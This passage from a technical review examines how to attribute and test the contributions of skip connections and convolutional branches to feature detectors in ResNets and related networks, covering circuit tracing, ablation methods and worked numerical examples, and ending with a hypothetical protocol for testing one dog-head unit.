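| Receive no relevance | 0.510 | 0.510 |
| Receive a share | 0.517 | 0.545 |

Including every skip connection and splitting by size worked best. Ordinary relevance propagation scored 0.011, and Grad-CAM, the best of the other established methods compared, scored 0.371. Much of the advantage comes from rounding the finished pixel map to a few levels, a step unrelated to the addition. Rounding raised the score from 0.376 to 0.510, a gain about four times the largest difference between the splitting rules.

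These scores measure whether the method finds the pixels that matter for a class, not whether it correctly divides a single unit's activation between an older feature and a newer one. A method could assign the wrong route at many additions and still highlight the dog's head, because both routes lead back to the same part of the photograph.

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2025) calculates the contributions through the two routes into the residual sum separately and normalizes both before adding them, because a difference in magnitude causes artefacts in the pixel map. However, that difference may be useful for studying how features mix, since it can show which route mattered more.

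### Growing a circuit from one photograph

Attribution gives a long list of contributions, most of them small. A circuit reduces the list to a few units and the connections between them. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025), in *Granular Concept Circuits*, build such circuits for a single photograph and tested the method on ResNet-50, among other networks. Their algorithm works forwards:

1. Choose as starting points the units whose activation on this photograph is in the top 1% of their activations across the dataset.
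2. Set one starting unit to zero and measure how far each unit in the next layer falls. Ignore units that rise, and divide each fall by the total. This is the neuron sensitivity score.
3. Compare the images that most strongly activate the two units. The semantic flow score is the share of the first unit's top images that are also among the second unit's.
4. Connect the two units if both scores are high enough.
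5. Repeat from the newly connected units until there are no more connections, then do the same for the other starting points.

Suppose zeroing a fur unit lowers a dog-head unit from 8 to 5 and an ear unit from 4 to 3, and raises a car unit from 2 to 3. The falls are 3 and 1, so the sensitivity scores are 0.75 for the dog head, 0.25 for the ear and 0 for the car. If 10 of the fur unit's 50 top images are also top images for the dog-head unit, the semantic flow score is 0.2.

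The sensitivity threshold comes from a statistical method for finding unusually large values, and the semantic threshold is the average score in the target layer. To trace a given late unit with this algorithm, a researcher would have to look for the circuits that reach it.

One photograph can have many circuits. For a photograph of a scoreboard, the algorithm found 17, including circuits for the sky, the flags and the clock. For one of a peacock, one circuit went from blue tones after block 1.0 to blue scales and textured blue surfaces after blocks 1.1 and 1.2, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects after block 2.0.

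In this sequence, a feature appears to become more specific with each block, but the circuit does not show how. The circuit's units in ResNet-50 are the outputs of the 16 residual blocks, so zeroing a unit removes its value from both the skip connection and the input to the next block's convolutions. The sensitivity score does not separate these two effects.

The skip connection also strengthens the measured connection between the same channel in consecutive blocks. If channel 12 is 3 after one block, zeroing it lowers channel 12 after the next block by 3, provided that Pre does not change and the sum stays positive. The two outputs will often share top images too, because the later one contains a copy of the earlier one. A chain of connections in a ResNet circuit may therefore consist largely of one feature that the skip connection carries along. Zeroing the value separately on the skip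 connection and on the input to the convolutions would distinguish their effects.

Two other choices in the algorithm make combinations harder to find. It discards negative effects, so it cannot show a block subtracting evidence, as in the teddy bear example. It also requires connected units to share top images. A wheel unit and a car unit may have few top images in common if the strongest wheel images are close-ups of bicycles, even though the car unit depends on wheels.

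To evaluate the circuits, Kwon and colleagues set all their units to zero for 100 ImageNet photographs and measured the average class score, before its conversion into a probability:

| | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact network | 17.17 | 17.46 | 20.94 |
| Without the circuits | 6.41 | 6.18 | 12.93 |
| Without as many units outside the circuits | 16.12 | 14.58 | 19.93 |
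| Without as many random units | 15.66 | 13.80 | 19.03 |

The circuits clearly contain units that matter. Removing these units also did far more damage than removing other units in VGG-19, which has no skip connections, so the method does not depend on a residual stream. The comparison somewhat favors the circuits, because they start from units that are unusually active on the photograph, and zeroing those disturbs the network more than zeroing units that were nearly inactive. Equally active units outside the circuits would be a stricter control.

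In a separate test, removing individual connections from the last block of ResNet-50, starting with the most sensitive, consistently reduced performance. Performance fell slightly faster with an earlier method that uses gradients to find one circuit per class, which suggests that the earlier method ranked the connections at least as well.

In a study with 33 participants, the circuits scored 3.65 out of 5 for relevance to the photograph, and more than 90% of participants found the connections appropriate. This is evidence that the circuits make sense to people, but a circuit that only followed one feature through a stage would probably also look sensible.

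### Concepts as clusters instead of channels

A circuit of single units misses concepts that are spread across several channels. *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)* (Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis, 2024) instead groups similar image regions. It divides 50 photographs of a class into regions according to the network's activations, then clusters the regions separately at each chosen layer. The centre of each cluster represents a concept, such as "wheel" or "asphalt".

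To connect an earlier concept to a later one, Kowal and colleagues train a linear classifier to distinguish regions showing the earlier concept from random images. This gives a direction in the earlier layer's activation space. For each region showing the later concept, they use the gradient to check whether a small step in that direction would bring the later activations closer to the later concept's centre. The weight of the connection is the share of regions where the step would do this, so 40 regions out of 50 gives a weight of 0.8. An unrelated direction should give about 0.5.

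The weight measures how often a feature's effect has the right sign, regardless of the effect's size. A feature that always helps a little gets a weight of 1, while one that helps greatly on 80% of regions gets 0.8. The weight therefore does not measure the feature's share of the later activation.

In ResNet-50, the average number of concepts per class fell from 10.4 after stage 1 to 3.0 after stage 4. The few left in the last layers typically separated the object from its background. The method also helped explain why the network misclassified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The network matched the wheels and handlebars to tricycle concepts, but from stage 2 onwards it matched the collapsible hood to rickshaw concepts.

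Kowal and colleagues took activations from ResNet-50 after whole stages or whole blocks. The gradient between two such points runs through both the skip connections and the convolutions, so this method doesn't separate their effects either. When the points are a stage apart, the gradient also crosses a downsampling block, and each connection the method reports combines every route through the stage.

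*ConceptFlow* (Mu, Dou and colleagues, 2025) starts from a list of concepts chosen by people. For each filter, it makes an image of the pattern the filter has learned and overlays it on a photograph. A separate attention module scores how strongly the result matches each concept. If the scores for "cornered shape" in one filter and "digit 7" in a filter of the next layer rise and fall together across many photographs, *ConceptFlow* counts this as a path between the two concepts.

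The tests used small plain networks with three and five convolutional layers. These have no skip connections, so there was no need to separate a skip connection from a branch. When the task was to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, removing about 30% of the connections along such paths reduced accuracy to roughly 50%, which is chance. Removing nearly 95% of the other connections still left accuracy at about 60%.

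The paths thus include connections the network needs, but the scores show only correlation. Two filters can respond to the same photographs because both receive input from a third. In a ResNet, the correlations would be even harder to interpret, because the skip connection makes the same channel similar before and after a block whether or not the convolutions add anything.

### Reading the last layer of CLIP exactly

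After the last block of CLIP's ResNet versions, no further ReLU stands in the way, so Bu and Gandelsman could divide the network's output exactly among that block's channels. The only remaining layer is an attention pooling layer, which replaces the averaging step of an ordinary ResNet. It has several attention heads. Each head assigns a weight to every position of the final feature map and has learned one vector for every channel. The network's output is the sum

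output = Σ (attention weight × activation × vector)

over all channels, heads and positions. Suppose a butterfly channel is 4 at one position and 10 at another, and a head gives these positions weights of 0.5 and 0.1. Leaving aside the learned position terms, the channel contributes 0.5 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 3 times its vector through that head. CLIP places images and captions in the same space, so researchers can compare this contribution directly with words.

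Bu and Gandelsman treated every combination of a channel and a head as a separate component, which they call a neuron-head pair. Channel 624 responded most to butterflies. The pair of channel 624 and head 21 contributed most on pictures of butterflies on clothing, a narrower concept. Head 21 alone had no obvious connection with butterflies, and the words that described it best included "slr" and "jetta". Some of the pair's top images still did not fit, so splitting channels by head reduces the mixing of concepts but does not eliminate it.

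A small share of the pairs accounted for most of the network's accuracy. When Bu and Gandelsman kept a fixed 20% of the pairs and replaced the contributions of the rest with their averages, ImageNet accuracy fell by only about 5% from the intact network's 70.7%. Keeping whole channels instead of pairs preserved less accuracy, with a difference of nearly 38% when only the top 10% of components were kept.

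The sum is exact only for the attention weights the network computed for a given photograph. Those weights also depend on the channels, so changing one channel could change how much the heads use the others.

The method uses the final output of the last block, which combines In and Pre. The local sum can also be used to split the contribution exactly between the two, though Bu and Gandelsman do not do this. In the example, suppose the 4 consists of In = 1 and Pre = 3, and the 10 of In = 4 and Pre = 6. The skip connection then supplies 0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 0.9 of the contribution, and the convolutions supply 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 6 = 2.1. Going back another block would again require going through the ReLUs.

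The residual stream of a vision transformer is a plain sum, so this kind of division extends to every layer, but tracing how the layers influence one another still requires approximations. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) uses a gradient method to connect features in successive layers. Correcting for noisy gradients raised its score from 74% to 94% on a measure of how well its circuits reproduce the network's output.

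### Whether a traced circuit is stable

The result of a trace also depends on which photographs are used. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) point out that adding or replacing a few examples of the same concept can change a circuit unpredictably. To address this, they run the tracing method many times, each time on a random subset of the photographs. They keep a unit if it appears in more than a share τ of the resulting circuits, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise make no decision.

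If each photograph has a probability p of deletion, the decisions about the remaining units are guaranteed, at a chosen level of statistical confidence, to survive up to r added, removed or replaced photographs:

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

The brackets mean rounding down. With τ = 0.9 and p = 0.9, the ratio is 4.8, so the guarantee covers four changes. Lowering p to 0.6 reduces this to one. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the tracing method still works when most of its photographs are removed.

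Anani and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, ResNet-101 and a vision transformer. In a circuit for African crocodiles, the procedure kept a unit for teeth and dropped one for birds. On photographs unlike those used to find the circuits, the stable circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer units.

Stability rules out accidents of sampling but not consistent errors. If every crocodile photograph shows water, a unit that detects water will pass the stability test. Similarly, a circuit could look stable because the rule assigns too much relevance to the skip connection on every sample. Testing whether a unit actually needs the skip connection's input requires intervening on In and Pre separately.

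## Testing whether the skip connection does the combining

Tracing methods suggest which earlier features a dog-head unit uses. To find out whether the unit needs the value that arrives by the skip connection, researchers have to change that value and measure the effect. They can change it in two places. Suppose channel 12 brings a value of 3 into a block, the convolutions add 5 to the channel, and 2 of those 5 depend on the channel's own input:

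| Channel 12 set to zero | In | Pre | Post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| At the addition | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| At the input of the convolutions | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| In both places | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Changing the old feature's value at the addition tests whether the unit depends on that feature as part of its sum, while changing it at the input of the convolutions tests whether they use a feature that the skip connection has preserved. In the ResNet-18 ablation, Longon removed In and Pre together by replacing Post.

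### Choosing a replacement value

The usual replacements are zero, the channel's mean, and the channel's value on another photograph. In most blocks, zero is a common value of In and means that the feature is absent, but it doesn't have that meaning in a downsampling block. Setting Pre to zero makes the block leave the channel unchanged, which is unusual if Pre is normally around −3.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that replacing an activation with a mean or a swapped value removes only the information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a researcher averages In over dog photographs, the mean still contains whatever those photographs have in common. A test of a dog-head unit should therefore take its replacement values from photographs without dogs.

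Simple arithmetic gives the unit's new activation after a change at the addition, so it is more informative to measure how well the unit still separates dog heads from everything else. One suitable score compares many pairs of positions, one on a dog head and one elsewhere, and is the fraction of pairs in which In + Pre is higher on the dog head. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Unlike IoU, this score needs no threshold, so replacing a term with zero or with its mean gives the same result.

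A mean and a swap can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose Pre is 4 higher on dog heads than elsewhere, with a standard deviation of 3, and In varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. If both follow bell curves, the scores are:

| In on dog heads | Intact unit | In set to its mean | In swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same average as elsewhere | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 3 higher than elsewhere | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.71 |

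Setting In to its mean improves the detector when In is unrelated to dog heads, because this removes irrelevant variation. When In does help, the same replacement hardly changes the score, because the harm from losing evidence nearly cancels the benefit of removing variation. Swapping In between photographs keeps the variation and breaks only its link with the photograph, so the score falls only when In is informative. Setting In to its mean is still useful because it shows how well Pre would detect dog heads by itself.

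Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the network treat the input as a different one or put the network into a state it never encountered in training. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant that changes the network's predictions least. They tested this in GPT-2 small, a language model, by removing single components during a sentence-completion task. For the median component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the mean and 18% as much as a random swap. Most of the damage from the usual methods was therefore due to spoofing. Spoofing's share may be smaller for In, where zero is often a natural value, but nobody seems to have measured it.

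### Unnatural combinations

A swapped value can be normal by itself and still form an unnatural combination with the other channels. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* with two channels whose natural values fill a disc of radius 1. Taking the first value from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the disc's edge, gives (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and outside the disc. They prove that swaps can produce combinations outside the natural range unless that range is a box aligned with the channels.

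Some of these departures are harmless. If the next filter has weights of 1 and −1 for two channels, adding 3 to both leaves its output unchanged. Other departures can activate pathways that are never active for photographs. Suppose a later unit responds only when fur and a wheel are at the same position. Swapping a fur value into the activations for a photograph of a car could activate that unit, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that fur normally affects the prediction through it. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim a researcher wants to make.

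### Compensation by later blocks

Later layers can also hide the effect of an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes language models in which later layers partly compensate for a removed one. For ablations at layer 23 of a 32-layer model, this compensation explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed.

Such compensation can occur even when the later block applies the same rule as before. Suppose an early block adds 4 to a channel that starts at 0, and a later block always subtracts half of what it receives, leaving 2. Removing the early contribution also removes the subtraction, so the final value falls by 2 rather than 4, and the later block seems to have offset half the loss.

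Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, found this pattern in four language models that judged statements true or false. They varied the strength of an important signal instead of only removing it, and measured how much each later component contributed to the verdict. Of 81 components that the signal could reach, 68 changed their contribution roughly in proportion to its strength, and 52 of these counteracted it. They selected components whose weights linked them to words for truth or falsity, so the proportions may not be typical.

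The same method would work in a ResNet. Researchers could reduce In to 75%, 50%, 25% and 0% of its normal value and plot the final effect. A straight line would suggest a constant counterweight, while a sudden bend would suggest that something switches on when the signal disappears. ReLUs can also cause bends, so the researchers would need to check which ReLUs switch.

A change at the addition in ResNet-18's last block, block 4.1, cannot trigger hidden pathways or compensation later in the network, because only the ReLU, the averaging over positions and one layer of weights remain. If removing In lowers a channel by 5 at 7 of its 49 positions, the channel's average falls by 35/49 ≈ 0.71. With a class weight of 0.2, the score for that class falls by about 0.14.

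### Controls

A drop in accuracy after ablating a channel is hard to interpret without a comparison. Random channels are a useful control if they resemble the tested channel in average activation, variability and weight for the dog classes. Ablating channels that are nearly always zero would barely change accuracy, so almost any tested channel would look important by comparison.

Another control is a disturbance of the same size as the ablation. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* takes the change that an ablation makes to each channel and applies it to a different channel. A change of (−3, 0, 1) might become (0, 1, −3), which has the same length but no longer matches what the block computed. If the real ablation lowers accuracy by 4 points and the shuffled one by 3, only 1 point depends on the content of the block's output.

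This difference reached 4.2 points for single blocks of DeiT-Small and 1.0 point for Swin-T, both vision transformers. It was small in MambaVision, but removing all blocks of one type there did 3.7 to 8.4 times as much damage as the single-block removals added together. Shuffled changes of equal size reproduced much less of this excess damage. Testing dog-head units one at a time could miss joint effects in the same way, so researchers should also remove In from all similar units at once.

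In a standard ResNet, the ReLU after the addition makes it harder to match the sizes of two disturbances. A change of −3 lowers a channel at 5 to 2 but has no effect on a channel already at zero. Two disturbances of equal size before the ReLU can therefore differ in size after it, so researchers should compare them after the ReLU.

### How far to trust feature visualizations

The mix ratios for ResNet-18 depend on optimized images, and there is reason to doubt that networks process these like photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) first showed that someone with access to a network can manipulate its visualizations. They added a circuit to InceptionV1 that distinguishes photographs from optimized images and makes the units behave differently on each. The last layer's visualizations then showed the patterns of other units, while top-1 accuracy fell only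 from 69.1% to 68.7%.

One experiment made the visualizations of all 512 units in a ResNet-50 layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. It added a term to each unit that is zero on photographs but grows large during optimization, because optimized images activate units much more strongly than photographs do.

A residual addition also adds one term to another. Pre could stay near zero on every photograph and dominate only on the image optimized for it. The mix ratio would then indicate replacement, even though In drives the channel on every photograph. There is no evidence that this happens in ResNet-18, but recording In and Pre on photographs would show whether it does.

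Geirhos and colleagues also tested an unmodified InceptionV1. They compared the activations from photographs of a class with those from the optimized image for the same class. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimized images scored around 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

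They also prove that, without strong additional knowledge of a unit, the images that activate it most and least cannot guarantee a correct prediction of even whether a new input will produce a high or low activation. Knowing a function's maximum gives little information about its other values. For example, two units could share the same most activating image while one responds to all dogs and the other only to that image.

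Geirhos and colleagues still recommend visualizations for exploration, but not for confirming a hypothesis. Their test covered only class units in the last layer of one network. An optimized image could show the right concept even if it activates unusual early features, so a "dog head" label might be correct. How an image activates the unit matters more when asking whether a response came from In or Pre. Photographs are then the better evidence, although the researchers warn that even combining them with visualizations does not guarantee a reliable interpretation.

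### The pairwise test

Removing one block's contribution can change what a later block computes. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured this change in language transformers. Let h be the residual stream before block i, and let g be what a block adds to it. For a later block j, the change is

δ = g_j(h + g_i(h)) − g_j(h)

The first term is block j's output when it receives block i's contribution, and the second is block j's output without that contribution. If δ is zero, the two outputs are the same. To compare layers, Kim and Lim divide the length of δ by the length of block j's normal output. For neighbouring layers, this ratio rose during training in all seven models, from 0.30–0.43 at the earliest available point to 0.52–0.80 at the end. The ratio can exceed 1, so it should not be read as a percentage of the output.

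They then subtracted δ from the residual stream and, for comparison, made a random change of the same length, measuring how each affected perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In Pythia-1B, subtracting δ multiplied perplexity by 14.5, while the random change multiplied it by 2.1. Subtracting δ was also more harmful than the random change in every other model, and for groups of up to six layers.

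Kim and Lim did not test ResNets, but the calculation would also work within a stage. For the last two blocks of ResNet-50, a researcher would:

1. Record the activations x that enter block 4.1.
2. Run block 4.1 normally to get its output x′.
3. Run the convolutions of block 4.2 once on x′ and once on x, with the same fixed batch normalization.
4. Subtract the two values of Pre in the dog-head channel.

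If Pre is 20 on x′ and 8 on x, then δ is 12 and the ratio is 0.6. In a standard ResNet, a ReLU follows the addition, so x′ is ReLU(x + g(x)) rather than x + g(x). The comparison still works, but Kim and Lim's exact decomposition of the whole output applies only without that ReLU, as in pre-activation ResNets.

The test does not detect mixing at the addition. If block 4.1 adds fur evidence to a channel and block 4.2 independently adds ear evidence to it, δ is zero even though the channel combines both. A large δ, on the other hand, shows only that the later block uses the earlier block's output. Suppose fur is already in the stream and the earlier block adds an ear. Here are two possible later blocks:

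| Later block responds to | Fur and ear | Fur only | Ear only | Neither | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur and ear together | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ears alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

δ is the same because it compares only the first two situations. To see whether the block combines the features, the researcher also has to remove the fur. The joint effect is the output with both features, minus the outputs with each alone, plus the output with neither. It is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the block that needs both and 1 − 0 − 1 + 0 = 0 for the block that detects ears.

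### Training without skip connections

Interventions on a trained ResNet cannot show whether the same detectors would have formed without skip connections. To test that, researchers have to train a second network without them, as Kobayashi and Shouno did when they compared a 34-layer ResNet with a plain network of the same depth. Their examples compare channel 18 of the ResNet with channel 19 of the plain network and stop at the seventh convolutional layer, where the receptive field is 59 pixels wide. They found higher layers harder to analyze, so the comparison provides no evidence about dog-head units.

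A difference between such networks could also come from how well they trained. The 34-layer plain network of He and colleagues was clearly less accurate than the matching ResNet, so if it had fewer dog-head detectors, the cause might be worse training in general rather than the missing addition of earlier features. Comparing their 18-layer networks would be fairer because the plain network and the ResNet had almost equal errors.

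Depth also limits these comparisons. When Li and Papyan removed the skip connections from networks with 16 blocks, training failed to converge, so they used eight blocks. The pair of networks they show has fully connected layers rather than convolutions. Other techniques can make deeper plain networks trainable, but then the networks being compared differ in more than the skip connection. *RepVGG* (2021) cites a plain network that reached 74.6% accuracy on ImageNet with careful initialization and a different activation function, among other techniques. It had 147 million parameters, while the ResNet-101 it was compared with reached 76.6% with 45 million.

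Stopping a ResNet early, when its accuracy matches that of the plain network, would remove the difference in accuracy but create a difference in training time. It would help to report results for both the early-stopped and the fully trained ResNet. Each kind of network also needs several training runs with different random starting weights, since one run might produce more dog-head units than another by chance.

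Channel numbers do not correspond between separately trained networks, so researchers must compare the number and quality of detectors, or match units by their responses to the same photographs. For scale-invariant channels, Longon suggests checking whether the plain network learns small and large versions of a feature in one layer, where the next convolution could combine them.

### Weakening the skip connection

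Researchers can also keep the skip connection but reduce its strength. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Connections Harm Generative Representation Learning*, argue that full-strength skip connections carry an "echo of shallower representations" into deep layers. Fine detail from early layers would then make it harder to learn abstract features. Their blocks multiply the old value by a factor α that falls steadily with depth:

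xₗ₊₁ = αₗxₗ + f(xₗ)

If three blocks multiply their skip connections by 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, an early value of 10 contributes 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 5.04 to the final sum through those connections. The settings that worked best reduced the input's direct contribution to between 0.1% and 1%.

Most of the evidence comes from vision transformers that learn without labels by reconstructing hidden parts of images. Zhang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the resulting features, and its ImageNet accuracy rose from 67.8% to 72.7%. A classifier that only looks up the most similar training images improved from 27.4% to 63.9%. When they retrained the whole network for classification, accuracy fell from 83.6% to 82.9%.

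The modified network also had new connections that carried early detail directly to the part that reconstructs the image. On a smaller dataset, removing these connections lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 61.5%. Weakening the main skip connections therefore helped when the new connections supplied the detail needed for reconstruction.

The effect was much smaller in image classification, which does not require reconstruction. On a small subset of ImageNet, a ResNet-18 with a final factor of 0.7 reached 94.4% accuracy, compared with 93.6% at full strength. Its last features also varied along fewer directions. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign of abstraction, but they did not test what single units detect or how In and Pre contribute to those units.

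A smaller α may not change the balance between old and new features. If In is 4 and Pre is 6, their sum is 10. With α = 0.5, In contributes 2, but the block can learn to halve Pre to 3, so the sum is 5 and the proportions stay the same. The following batch normalization can compensate for the smaller scale, and the last layer can use larger weights. The ResNet can therefore represent the same functions as before, and α affects only which of them training tends to find. Researchers need to measure In and Pre after training rather than assume that α has weakened the old features.

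Meng and colleagues reported that ResNet-18 was 0.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet than an 18-layer RepVGG, whose skip connections don't bypass a ReLU. Since the two networks are similarly accurate, comparing their detectors with each other and with those in an 18-layer plain network could show whether bypassing the ReLU matters for combining features.

### A hypothetical test of one dog-head unit

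The following protocol and its results are hypothetical. The unit is a channel in block 4.2, the last block of ResNet-50. The hypothesis is that In carries evidence of fur from earlier layers, Pre adds newer evidence of a muzzle, and their sum detects dog heads better than either term alone.

1. **Photographs.** Collect dog heads and difficult alternatives, such as dogs facing away, cat heads and teddy bears. Use one half to choose the unit and the other half to test it.
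2. **Separate scores.** Record In and Pre, and calculate how well each of them and their sum separate dog heads from the alternatives.
3. **Swaps.** At the addition, replace In with its value from photographs without dogs, then restore it and do the same with Pre.
4. **Control for swapping.** Exchange In among dog heads, and separately among the alternatives. The score should hardly change if the swap itself does no damage.
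5. **Age of the feature.** In the same channel of block 4.1, replace Pre with its value from another photograph. If In still responds to fur in block 4.2, the fur evidence came from block 4.0 or earlier.
6. **Route.** Remove the fur channels only from the input of block 4.2's convolutions. If Pre then stops responding to muzzles, the convolutions also combine the two features.
7. **Effect on the prediction.** Remove In at the addition and measure the scores of the dog classes. Compare this with changes of equal size in 100 channels of similar activity and class weight.

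Steps 2 and 3 could give four different patterns, even though the intact unit performs equally well in all of them. The figures assume that In and Pre are normally distributed and are independent except where they carry the same evidence. A term with no evidence hardly varies.

| Score | In and Pre add different evidence | Both carry the same evidence | In is already the detector | Pre is the detector |
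|---|---|---|---|---|
| In alone | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.50 |
| Pre alone | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| In + Pre | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| In swapped | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Pre swapped | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.50 |

The hypothesis would be supported if In and Pre carry different evidence, In responds to fur, and step 5 confirms that this response comes from an earlier layer. The other three patterns would count against it. Swapping In is not enough by itself, because the score also falls when In only duplicates Pre, so the separate scores are needed to detect duplication.

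If removing In harms the dog classes no more than the control changes do, the network may combine the features in this unit without relying on the result. If Pre loses its response to muzzles in step 6, the skip connection also helps by preserving the fur signal for the convolutions.

Even a clear positive result would apply only to this unit in this network. To test whether such units need skip connections to form, researchers would train several pairs of 18-layer networks, one with skip connections and one without, and count the dog-head units in each that score at least 0.86. If the plain networks had as many, skip connections would be only one way to build such a detector.
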